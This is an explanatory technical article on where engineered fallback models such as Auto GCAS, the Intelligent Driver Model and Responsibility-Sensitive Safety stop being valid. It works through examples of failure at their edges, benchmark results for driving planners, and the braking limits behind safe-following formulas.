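# Validity envelopes of engineered fallback models and failure at their edges

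## What a fallback model is and where it stops being valid

An engineered model is a formula, rule or control law that people write from their knowledge of a field, rather than one a computer learns from data. Examples include a doctor's dosing equation and the control law that turns a pilot's stick movement into a movement of the tail. Many automated systems keep such a model in reserve as a fallback. A fallback is the model or manoeuvre that takes over when the main system is missing, or when its operators or its own checks reject it. When the main system is learned, as a neural network is, passing a decision to the fallback is called a handover. A handover often happens because an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train the learned system.

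F-16 fighter aircraft carry a simple fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Its designers chose this single manoeuvre over having the computer work out the best escape path for each emergency. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

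That choice shows why engineers keep hand-written models in reserve. They can verify a fixed manoeuvre before anyone flies with it, and it needs little onboard computing power. Pilots can also understand it, and this one matched their training. The systems that a fallback backs up are harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that neural network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences took a similar view of software in general, writing that "there is no alternative to simplicity", a line the computer scientist Lui Sha quotes in *CPS Runtime Architecture And Automated Transformation of Applications*.

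The usual way to build a fallback into a system is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. A main controller, which may be too complex for anyone to verify, proposes each action. A monitor decides at runtime whether that controller may keep acting, by comparing the system's present or predicted state with a boundary that the designers set in advance. The fallback continuously computes its own command, so one is always ready. A switch sends the main controller's command while the check succeeds and the fallback's command when it fails. Some designs switch back as soon as the system is within the boundary again, while Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Crenshaw (2008) described the aim as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. In the original form, engineers prove the fallback safe beforehand, but *The Black-Box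 Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at runtime.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with an example that involves no physics. An engineer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. The engineer lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add or delete items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the combination is correct even when the fast program fails.

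A fallback that steers a machine differs from one that sorts a list in two ways. First, a command to an aircraft, unlike a sorted list, often cannot be checked for correctness before use, so the monitor has to check whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the fallback can handle. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the secondary controller derives from control laws that had served the older 747 for over 25 years. While the newer and more elaborate controller is in use, the aircraft should stay where the secondary one could keep it stable. Second, and more important, the slow sorting program is correct for every possible list, whereas a control law depends on assumptions about air, wings and speed. Proving that the software computes the law correctly does not make those assumptions true. Simplicity even has a drawback here, because a model becomes simple by leaving things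 out.

### The validity envelope

The validity envelope of a model is the set of conditions in which its error stays within a stated tolerance. A pendulum makes a harmless example. The textbook formula for the time of one full swing, there and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a length of one metre it gives about 2.01 seconds. The formula comes from an approximation. The force that pulls the pendulum back towards the middle is proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, and the derivation replaces the sine with the angle itself. For small angles the two are nearly equal. For large ones the real force is weaker than the approximate one, so the real pendulum takes longer. To a good approximation, the true time exceeds the formula's by a fraction θ²/16, where θ is the greatest angle of the swing in radians, and further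 terms become important as the swing grows.

At a swing of 20 degrees from the vertical, the formula is about 0.8% off, and at 90 degrees the pendulum's true period is 18% longer than the formula gives. The error stays within 0.1% up to about 7 degrees, within 1% up to about 23 degrees, and within 5% up to about 50 degrees. A model's validity envelope is therefore defined only once someone has specified how much error is acceptable and for what purpose.

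The formula also gives no sign that the edge is near. It returns 2.01 seconds for a swing of 2 degrees and 2.01 seconds for a swing of 90, because it takes only length and gravity. The angle is a hidden condition: something that affects whether a model is right but is not among its inputs. In symbols, let x stand for the inputs, h for the hidden conditions, m(x) for the model's answer and y(x, h) for the true one. The envelope for a tolerance ε is then the set of all pairs (x, h) for which

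|m(x) − y(x, h)| ≤ ε.

The true answer depends on both x and h, while a computer running the model receives x alone.

### From experimental frames to validity frames

The idea of attaching conditions to a model comes from the theory of simulation. Bernard Zeigler introduced the "experimental frame" in the early 1980s, according to Biglari and Denil (2023), *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames*. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002), in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation*, define it as a specification of the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. In their example, a crew fighting a forest fire needs a detailed map of where it will have spread in five hours, given the known fuel, wind and terrain. A planner deciding where to cut firebreaks needs a coarser prediction, perhaps only whether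 the flames reach the houses, but across a whole range of lightning, wind and rain. A model may serve one of these purposes and fail the other, so Zeigler and Sarjoughian treat validity as a relation among a model, a system and a frame. Basic validity requires the model and the system to agree "within acceptable tolerance" in every experiment that the frame allows. A fallback for rare emergencies needs a stronger form that they call predictive validity, which covers behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

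Later researchers, many of them at the University of Antwerp, attached the conditions to the model itself. In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023) define a validity frame as the collection of experimental frames in which a model validly represents its system. Whether the model counts as valid depends on how one measures its distance from the system and on the threshold set for that distance. In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) call much the same thing a "validity domain" and write it as a contract that gives a guarantee about accuracy only if an assumption about the operating conditions holds. Opinions differ on how settled the concept is. The survey *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) credits a series of works, including that of Mittal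 and colleagues, with clarifying Zeigler's vague notion, whereas Mittal and colleagues found the literature "highly ad-hoc" and short of formal definitions.

In practice, people find an envelope by measurement, which leaves gaps between the tested points. Mittal and colleagues tested two formulas for an electrical resistor at five temperatures, with a tolerance of 0.1 ohm. A formula that treats resistance as constant passed at four temperatures and failed at 180°C. They inferred an envelope of 31°C to 144°C, the lowest and highest temperatures at which it passed. The true upper edge lies somewhere between 144°C and 180°C, but five measurements are too few to locate it. A second formula, which takes temperature as an input, passed all five tests. Its inferred envelope ends at 180°C only because that was the highest temperature tested.

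The limits on separate quantities can also depend on one another. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, compared Ohm's law, the proportionality of voltage and current, with measurements on a real resistor. In air at 50°C, the law held to within 0.001 ampere up to 48.1 volts. The maximum voltage was different at other air temperatures. A specification sheet with one limit for voltage and another for temperature would therefore either allow some combinations where the law fails or exclude some where it holds.

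### Safe, recoverable and valid

An accurate fallback can still come too late. The safe set consists of the states in which no harm is occurring. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the fallback can still keep the system inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing, so its state is safe, but no braking can save it. (Their own vocabulary is different: they call the safe set the "constraint set" and apply the name "safe set" to the recoverable states alone.)

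For a car that brakes in a straight line the boundary is simple. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a can stop within a distance d only if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour and braking hard at 8 metres per second squared needs about 125 metres to stop. Once it has less than that distance left, it can't stop in time, even though it is still undamaged. A monitor that triggers only when the car is damaged, or two feet before the crash, is useless, so the boundary in a Simplex system has to follow the recoverable set.

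The recoverable set depends on the fallback, so a car that can swerve as well as brake has a larger set than one that can only brake. The fallback must also end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can stop in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, for instance in a circle. An automated road vehicle that cannot continue its trip seeks a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Despite its name, this state does not necessarily have the lowest possible risk, because the risk to other people depends on where the vehicle stops and what is around it.

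The validity envelope describes where a model is accurate, not where the system is safe or controllable. A pendulum swinging at 90 degrees is outside the small-angle formula's envelope but endangers no one. Inaccuracy becomes a safety problem when engineers use a model to work out the recoverable set. Suppose a monitor calculates stopping distance using a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second. The calculated distance is 25 metres, so with the wall 30 metres away the monitor reports that the car can still stop in time. If worn brakes deliver only half the assumed deceleration, the car needs 50 metres. Even if it brakes at once, it reaches the wall at nearly 13 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues state that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, safety guarantees derived from the model are invalid.

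### Three ways across the edge

A model can leave its envelope because an input leaves its range, as with the resistor at 60 volts or an aircraft flying too slowly for a recovery manoeuvre to work. This is the easiest departure to catch, since the system already has the value and only needs to compare it with a limit. Under the Auto GCAS requirements, the manoeuvre must not start when the aircraft is too slow or when its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle. At low speed, the system must also tell the pilot that the protection is unavailable. That message would not help an unconscious pilot, because knowing where a fallback stops working does not provide another one.

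A model can also fail when a condition outside its inputs changes, even if the inputs themselves stay normal. The constant-resistance formula fails this way at 180°C, with normal voltages and currents. Such changes can also happen gradually. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, stress that physical systems, unlike software, keep changing after deployment through wear, maintenance and user error. An unchanged model that matched its machine in the acceptance tests may therefore not match it some years later.

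The system may also misjudge which situation it is in, and so apply a sound model in the wrong place. Biglari and Denil simulated a car on a motorway behind two slower ones. To predict where the others will be, the car can use the formula for motion under constant acceleration, x(t) = ½at² + vt + x₀, which works as long as the others keep to their lanes. If the car directly ahead is about to change lane, the prediction has to come from a model that also simulates lane changes and needs much more computation. The system chooses between the two by checking that car's indicator light. In the simulation, the car pulled out when the light was off and stayed in its lane when it was flashing. If a camera missed the flashing light, the system would use the formula where it did not apply, even though the speeds and distances that went into it were all correct. Biglari and Denil class the indicator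 as an environmental factor outside the model, which makes it a hidden condition of the formula. This case differs from the others because the system has a way of telling the two situations apart, but that way fails. Auto GCAS has to guard against the same kind of error. If its navigation unit failed, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, performing its manoeuvre correctly for an attitude that the aircraft did not have.

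The conditions that trigger a fallback may also be the ones that make it invalid. Suppose a fleet of vehicles makes 10,000 trips, and conditions on 100 of them fall outside the fallback's envelope. The fallback is then valid on 99% of trips. Suppose also that the learned system hands over on 200 trips, and that 80 of these are among the 100 outside the envelope, because the same smoke or broken sensor affected both the learned system and the fallback. The fallback is then valid on only 120 of the 200 trips in which it acts, or 60%. Measuring the 60% requires a test on trips with a handover, because a test on randomly chosen trips would measure the 99%.

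## The Intelligent Driver Model in traffic it was not written for

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Researchers now also use it to move the simulated traffic in tests of automated cars, and sometimes to drive the automated car. It is attractive to engineers as a fallback because it is short and quick to compute, and each of its parameters has a plain meaning and can be measured on a real road.

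### What the formula calculates

The formula takes three inputs: the car's own speed v, the gap s between its front bumper and the rear bumper of the car ahead (the leader), and the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's. The result is an acceleration:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)²]

where s* is the gap that the driver would like to have:

s* = s0 + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

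The term a[1 − (v/v0)^4] describes driving on an empty road. A car starting from rest accelerates at its maximum rate a, and the acceleration falls to zero as the car approaches its desired speed v0. The term with (s*/s)² describes braking for the car ahead. When the actual gap s equals the desired gap s*, this braking roughly cancels the empty-road acceleration, and halving the actual gap quadruples the braking.

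The desired gap has three components. The first, s0, is the distance drivers leave in a stationary queue. The second, vT, is the distance the car covers in time T at speed v, so faster cars keep further back. The third grows when the car is catching up with its leader and shrinks when the leader is pulling away. It contains b, the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

This last component determines how the car approaches an obstacle. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary object at distance s must brake at a constant v²/(2s) to stop just in time. Treiber and colleagues showed that the formula gives roughly the square of that figure divided by b, the comfortable braking rate. If b is 1.67 metres per second squared and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, an obstacle 150 metres away requires braking of 1.3 metres per second squared, and the formula gives about 1.1.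 At 60 metres, the required braking is 3.3 and the formula gives about 6.7. The overreaction is deliberate, because braking harder than necessary at the start of an emergency brings the braking still required back down to the comfortable level.

The Intelligent Driver Model assumes one lane, one leader and a gap that changes smoothly. Treiber and colleagues restricted their study to situations in which lane changes are unimportant. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, the notes to an online traffic simulator, the model is strictly defined only when there is a leading vehicle and nothing else is in the way. Programmers extend it by treating a red light as a stationary car of zero length and an empty road as a leader a kilometre ahead. The model does not account for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, ice on the road or the leader's brake lights.

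The original evidence for the model also came from congestion rather than emergencies. Treiber and colleagues fed the measured flow and speed at both ends of a motorway section into a simulation and compared the congestion that formed in between with recordings. The simulated jams matched the real ones qualitatively. This supports using the model to study jams, but it gives little information about how a single car brakes when another suddenly appears in front of it.

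### A car cuts in

Common parameter values are v0 = 30 metres per second, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 0.73 and b = 1.67 metres per second squared, and s0 = 2 metres. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second when another, travelling at 15, moves into its lane 10 metres ahead. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, and the desired gap is

s* = 2 + 20 × 1.5 + (20 × 5)/(2√(0.73 × 1.67)) ≈ 2 + 30 + 45.3 = 77.3 metres.

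The actual gap is almost eight times smaller, so the acceleration is

0.73 × [1 − (20/30)^4 − (77.3/10)²] ≈ −43 metres per second squared.

This is more than four times the acceleration of gravity. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, take 8 metres per second squared as the hardest braking a car can physically achieve. If the other car keeps its speed, the follower can avoid a collision by braking at only Δv²/(2s), which is 25/20 or 1.25 metres per second squared.

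Cars often travel at 20 metres per second, close in on others at 5, or come within 10 metres of the car ahead, but the combination takes the formula outside its envelope, as with the resistor whose voltage limit depended on the air temperature. At these two speeds, the formula gives comfortable braking at a gap of about 44 metres, and braking above 8 metres per second squared once the gap is under about 22. A car that had been following the formula would have slowed down well before the gap reached 10 metres. A lane change produces that gap instantly, and the formula cannot represent how it arose.

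Kesting and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the original model, treated this as a defect for any car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance automatically. They simulated a car cutting in 10 metres ahead of an IDM car when both were driving at 80 kilometres per hour. There was no immediate danger because the gap wasn't closing, but the IDM car still reached the braking limit of 8 metres per second squared. They attributed this to the formula protecting against the worst case, in which the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill as hard as it can. Human drivers usually assume, and are usually right, that the leader won't do this.

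Their remedy adds a second estimate, the braking needed if the leader keeps its present acceleration for the next few seconds. For a leader at constant speed that is the Δv²/(2s) from above. Writing a_IDM for the original formula's acceleration and a_CAH for the second estimate, the new model keeps a_IDM whenever it is the milder of the two. Otherwise it uses

(1 − c) a_IDM + c[a_CAH + b tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH)/b)]

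with c = 0.99. The function tanh never goes below −1, so however extreme a_IDM becomes, the bracket asks for at most b more braking than a_CAH does. In the worked cut-in, the new model gives about 3.3 metres per second squared instead of 43.

The improved model left a smaller gap than the original when Kesting and colleagues simulated a more dangerous cut-in, with the follower travelling at 110 kilometres per hour and the other car at 80. Both models braked near the limit at first, but the new one eased off sooner and came within 4 metres of the other car, compared with 5.5 metres for the original. The new model also takes the leader's acceleration as an input, which removes one hidden condition, but the leader's next move remains hidden. The group reported that the new model, with some confidential additions, was already running in test cars.

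### Stopped cars that reverse

Excessive braking at least errs on the side of caution towards the car in front. The formula behaves more strangely in a queue. Let a car be stationary 1.5 metres behind another. With v = 0, the desired gap is just s0, or 2 metres, and the acceleration is

0.73 × [1 − (2/1.5)²] ≈ −0.57 metres per second squared.

A negative acceleration makes a stationary car reverse. With the parameters above and a stationary leader, the car backs up at no more than a quarter of a metre per second until the gap is about 2 metres, whereas real drivers stay where they are. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the leader's speed makes no difference, because the formula multiplies the closing speed by v, which is zero. Any stopped car with a gap smaller than s0 starts to reverse, even if its leader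 is already driving away.

For some starting conditions, the car never stops reversing. In one of their simulations, a car waits 1 metre behind another, with s0 set to 2 metres and the desired speed v0 to only 1 metre per second. After about 1.06 seconds its velocity diverges to minus infinity and the equations have no further solution. The cause is the term that normally prevents speeding, 1 − (v/v0)^4. Because the exponent is even, the term is negative whenever the car moves faster than v0 in either direction, so it slows a car driving forwards but accelerates a reversing car further backwards. This backward acceleration grows with the fourth power of the speed, which is fast enough for the speed to become infinite within a finite time.

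Albeaik and colleagues proved that this happens for a whole range of parameters, provided that the stopped car is close enough to its leader and the desired speed is below roughly s0/T. With the usual values of s0 and T, that limit is about 1.3 metres per second, or walking pace. The runaway is harder to trigger at motorway settings. With the parameters of the cut-in example and a stationary leader, the solution diverges only from gaps of roughly a tenth of a metre or less. The braking term causes the divergence in that case, because s* contains the square of the speed and the formula then squares s*. Such gaps are rare on real roads, but a simulation can create them when it moves a vehicle into another lane or onto a motorway from a slip road. Albeaik and colleagues expect unsuitable starting conditions to be frequent in such simulations.

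They also state a condition meant to guarantee a well-behaved solution, and conclude from it that two cars starting at equal speeds are safe at any gap. But in their own example, both cars start at rest, 1.5 metres apart, and the follower reverses. The model's formula gives a more reliable test. At zero speed the acceleration is a[1 − (s0/s)²], so a car that comes to rest will begin to reverse exactly when its gap is smaller than s0.

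Programmers have long known about the problem and correct it in their code. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* gives a typical rule. If the next step would make the speed negative, the program sets it to zero and works out where the car came to rest. Albeaik and colleagues object that results clipped in this way may no longer be a solution of any defined model. Properties proved for the original equation, such as the absence of collisions, might then be lost. The group therefore changed the equation itself and checked mathematically whether the changed versions have solutions.

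One version, the velocity projected IDM, is similar to clipping. It stops the car from moving backwards but lets the speed variable continue to fall below zero. When the leader drives off, the variable first has to return to zero, so the follower waits too long, and the closer it was to the leader at the start, the longer it waits. Another version multiplies the braking term by a factor that falls to zero as the car comes to rest, so that a stationary car can only accelerate forwards. The existence proof for that version assumes a leader that never stops, which excludes the stationary queue in which the problem arises. The simplest correction sets the acceleration to zero when the car is stationary and its gap is below s0. Albeaik and colleagues proved that this version has exactly one solution, that its speed is never negative and that its gap never closes, as long as the leader stops only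 a finite number of times. On the road, the car would behave almost the same as under the programmers' rule, but the proof would apply to the model that actually runs.

Another version of the model limits how hard the car can brake, as in real cars. Albeaik and colleagues simulated a follower starting at 5 metres per second, 1.5 metres behind a stationary leader, with braking limited to 1 metre per second squared. The follower passed through the leader. Their proof that the gap never closes requires braking to increase without limit as the gap shrinks, so it does not apply to real vehicles.

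### Planners built on the formula

A planner is the part of an automated car that decides where to drive and how fast. The simplest IDM planner follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed by the formula. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the nuPlan challenge in 2023, runs the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and combines each with three sideways positions (the lane's centre and one metre to either side). It simulates the 15 resulting paths, assuming that all other road users keep their current velocity. It then scores each path on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and drives the best one. If it predicts a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

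This search can avoid some of the formula's mistakes, because an alternative with a different target speed may score better. But all 15 paths stay within a metre of the same centre line, so the search still assumes a single lane. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) notes that the planner, by design, cannot change lanes.

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in simulations that start from real recordings, taken from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. A widely used selection called Val14 contains 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as turning left or waiting for a pedestrian. In each scene, a planner earns up to 100 points for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping clear of other vehicles. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, makes the scene's score zero. In the non-reactive test the other cars replay their recorded movements, while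 in the reactive test they respond to the planner's car. A second benchmark, interPlan, has 80 unusual scenes made by modifying nuPlan scenes by hand, with ten scenes of each of eight types. They include crashed cars blocking the way, construction zones and pedestrians who cross where they should not.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, compiled the following scores:

| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
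|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Replayed human driving | 93.5 | 80.3 | 14.8 |

Both planners lose more than half their points in the unusual scenes. Rule-based planning isn't uniquely fragile, though. FlowDrive, a purely learned planner, fell from 85.4 on the reactive test to 37.0 on interPlan, below PDM-Closed. (Planners that combine learned and rule-based parts did better than either.)

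PDM-Closed appears to do worst in scenes where it cannot make progress by staying in its lane. When Le Large and colleagues ran it with their own stricter collision check, it scored 42.7 overall. It scored zero when it had to get past crashed cars, 9.2 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle and 18.1 in construction zones. It scored between 61 and 62 in light, medium and heavy traffic, and 73.8 when it only had to edge past a parked vehicle, where a shift of one metre may be enough. The scores for individual scene types are rough because each type had only ten scenes.

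Low scores of this kind do not necessarily indicate danger. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on interPlan, it averaged 91.3 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, 100 for staying on the road and 44.9 for progress along the route, compared with 90.3 for progress on Val14. Most of the loss therefore comes from the car waiting behind obstacles it could drive around. A passenger would call that a failure, but an engineer choosing a fallback might accept it, depending on where the car is waiting.

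Two features of the benchmarks limit what the scores can show. The first is that the reactive cars on both nuPlan and interPlan follow IDM themselves, so a planner built on the formula is tested among cars that obey it. Distelzweig and colleagues describe such traffic as predictable and cooperative. The effect on total Val14 scores seems small, because both planners score almost the same when the other cars instead replay recordings of human drivers. But replayed cars cannot respond to the planner, so neither version shows how it copes with people who push in or hesitate.

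The other limitation is that interPlan lacks a human standard. Replayed human driving scores only 14.8 points, less than half of IDM's score. Le Large and colleagues do not explain the figure, but it is probably low because the recorded drivers were responding to the original scenes, so a replay does not react to obstacles the designers added later. The figure is therefore not evidence that IDM drives better than people. Nobody can tell from these scores how close to 100 a competent driver would come, or how much of PDM-Closed's shortfall is due to its rules and how much to the difficulty of the scenes.

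### Collision rates on Waymo recordings

Distelzweig and colleagues addressed the problem of uniform traffic by varying the other drivers. They took 1,000 scenes with many interactions from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, favoring those in which the car had to turn or change lanes. They then tested each planner in eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, replayed human drivers, and learned drivers with aggressive, normal or cautious habits.

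The IDM planner caused a collision in 1.7% of scenes among IDM cars and in 11.1% among the cautious learned drivers. For PDM-Closed, the rates were 1.7% and 6.9%. The change of traffic alone therefore multiplied the rate by about six for the IDM planner and about four for PDM-Closed. A test that used only IDM traffic would have missed most of these collisions.

The planners also rarely reached their goals. IDM did so in 5.5% to 21% of the scenes and PDM-Closed in 8.7% to 31.2%, depending on the traffic. Most of the scenes could be completed, since a learned driver reached its goal in 80% of them when the surrounding cars ran IDM, although it caused collisions in 4%. In 1,000 scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues drew at random from the same recordings, IDM reached its goal in 44% to 61% and PDM-Closed in 51% to 72%.

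*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable figures. The study also used Waymo recordings, but every car in a scene followed the same planner. IDM cars collided in 2.1% of scenes and cars running a version of PDM with six paths in 0.5%, and both reached their goals more than 96% of the time. The scenes were small, each a square 64 metres wide with the goal inside it, and often quiet. In about 20% of the Waymo recordings, the car under study never moves, and in about 30% no other road user is within 10 metres at the start.

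Wu and colleagues therefore trained a generator to add one vehicle to a realistic scene, with a position and destination likely to lead to a conflict. The added vehicle drove normally, and in the runs described here all the other cars followed IDM. The IDM planner hit something with the front of its own moving car in 0.1% of scenes taken directly from the recordings and 2.3% of generated scenes. For PDM the figure rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, a difference small enough to be chance in samples of about a thousand scenes. The comparison suggests that choosing among several simulated paths protects a car in some situations that IDM alone handles badly, even though IDM sets the speed along every path.

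## A provably safe following distance on a slippery road

The proof that cars following the Intelligent Driver Model never collide assumes that their brakes are unlimited in strength. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, accounts for the limits of real brakes. Its best-known rule gives the smallest gap at which a car can follow another and still be sure to stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test driving could not establish safety. In the United States, a fatal accident happens about once in a million hours of human driving. Showing statistically that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any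 change to the planning software.

RSS aims to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a crash. No rule can prevent every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop surrounding cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present the rules as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility.

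In a Simplex system, RSS can supply both the monitor and the fallback. While the gap is large enough, any planner, learned or not, may drive the car without restriction. When the gap becomes too small, the car must react within a fixed time and then brake at or above a guaranteed rate until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped.

### The formula and its proof

The formula describes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car is still accelerating when this happens, continues to accelerate throughout its reaction time, and then brakes at the lowest rate that its designers guarantee. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, b_r the guaranteed braking of the rear car and b_f the hardest braking of the front car. The minimum gap is

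d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

with any negative result counting as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour). The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration during it is at most 2 metres per second squared, the rear car can brake at 4 and the front car at no more than 8. Then

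d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres.

The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop. That is enough because the proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The rest of the argument extends this to a whole journey. Before the rear car can hit the front one, the gap has to shrink to the minimum. At that moment it is still just large enough, so the required braking prevents a collision whatever the front car does within its limits. The braking ends when the gap is sufficient again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not move off until the gap is sufficient. The same reasoning then applies each time the gap shrinks to the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies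 the rule formally, using the fact that the cars always keep enough distance to stop before colliding. A car with several others around it can apply the rule to each of them separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the amount of computation small.

If the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the third term doubles to 169 metres and the minimum gap rises to about 143 metres. The speeds and gap that the car measures are the same as before. The slippery road lowers the car's actual braking rate, but the formula still uses b_r, a constant that engineers chose in advance. A car that keeps a gap of 58 metres on the assumption that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but achieves only 2, hits the stationary front car at about 18 metres per second, or 66 kilometres per hour.

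The proof's assumption about the front car's brakes can also fail. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that a rear car with better brakes may hit the front car halfway through the manoeuvre, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. For example, if the rear car travels at 35 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 25 and brakes at 4, the formula gives a following distance of about 21 metres, assuming the same reaction as before. But the rear car gains about 27 metres before the two speeds are equal. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases, which requires a gap to remain when the speeds are equal.

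### What determines how hard a car can brake

Intel funded the work by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of the three researchers. Intel and Mobileye were then running a test fleet that used RSS, so the paper was not a hostile critique. It goes through the physics that the RSS formula condenses into two braking rates.

Friction between tyre and road limits braking. The maximum force is the coefficient of friction, μ, multiplied by the force that presses the car onto the road. A hill reduces that pressing force slightly, and on the way down gravity also pulls the car forwards, so on a downhill slope of angle θ the best possible deceleration is

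g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

With μ = 0.4, a car can brake at up to 3.9 metres per second squared on the flat and 2.9 on a downhill slope of one in ten. A bend reduces the friction available for braking, because the tyres must also push the car sideways. If the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared in total, a car taking a bend of 156 metres' radius at 25 metres per second needs 4 for turning. Because the two forces act at right angles, this leaves 3 for braking, and more becomes available as the car slows.

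Overheated or wet brakes, worn pads, cold tyres or shallow tread may make the rear car brake worse than its designers expected. The front car may brake better than expected if its owner has fitted stronger brakes or softer tyres. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1g, or 9.8 metres per second squared, but Koopman and colleagues point out that the coefficient of friction can exceed 1 for some materials, so a strict proof can assume that limit only if the tyres people may buy are restricted.

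Two cars on the same stretch of road may also have different grip. In snow, the front car might brake in a cleared wheel track while the rear car, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. This difference affects the required gap more than how slippery the road is overall. If both cars in the worked example can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the formula requires a gap of 26 metres, because the front car also takes a long time to stop. If the front car can brake at 4 while the rear car is limited to 2, the formula requires 104 metres. A gap of 58 metres would be safe on evenly slippery ice but not on a road with patches of ice.

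Slopes, bends, rain and worn tyres all reduce the rear car's braking, and engineers can allow for many such factors by using a lower b_r in the formula. Conditions may even vary during the stop, because the proof requires only a lower limit on the rear car's braking and an upper limit on the front car's. But the guarantee no longer holds if either limit is broken partway through. Suppose the rear car starts 58 metres back, which is far enough if it can brake at 4 metres per second squared until it stops. If it brakes at that rate for two seconds and then reaches ice on which it can brake at only 1, it hits the front car at nearly 16 metres per second.

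Errors about the front car can increase the required gap only by a limited amount, at least while that car does not move backwards. Koopman and colleagues' list of possible surprises includes a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the front car dead. The last term of the formula then drops to zero, and a gap of 97 metres is still enough in the worked example. Errors about the rear car's own braking can increase the required gap by any amount, because it grows without limit as b_r approaches zero. On a downhill slope of one in ten with μ = 0.1, a value typical of ice, the best possible deceleration is zero, so no following distance is long enough.

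Koopman and colleagues describe a case of this kind in a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and partway up the other. The rear car, which had left a large gap, starts down on dry road, reaches the ice and cannot stop. The front car slides backwards, and the two collide at the bottom. RSS has a separate rule for cars moving towards each other, but it also relies on both being able to brake.

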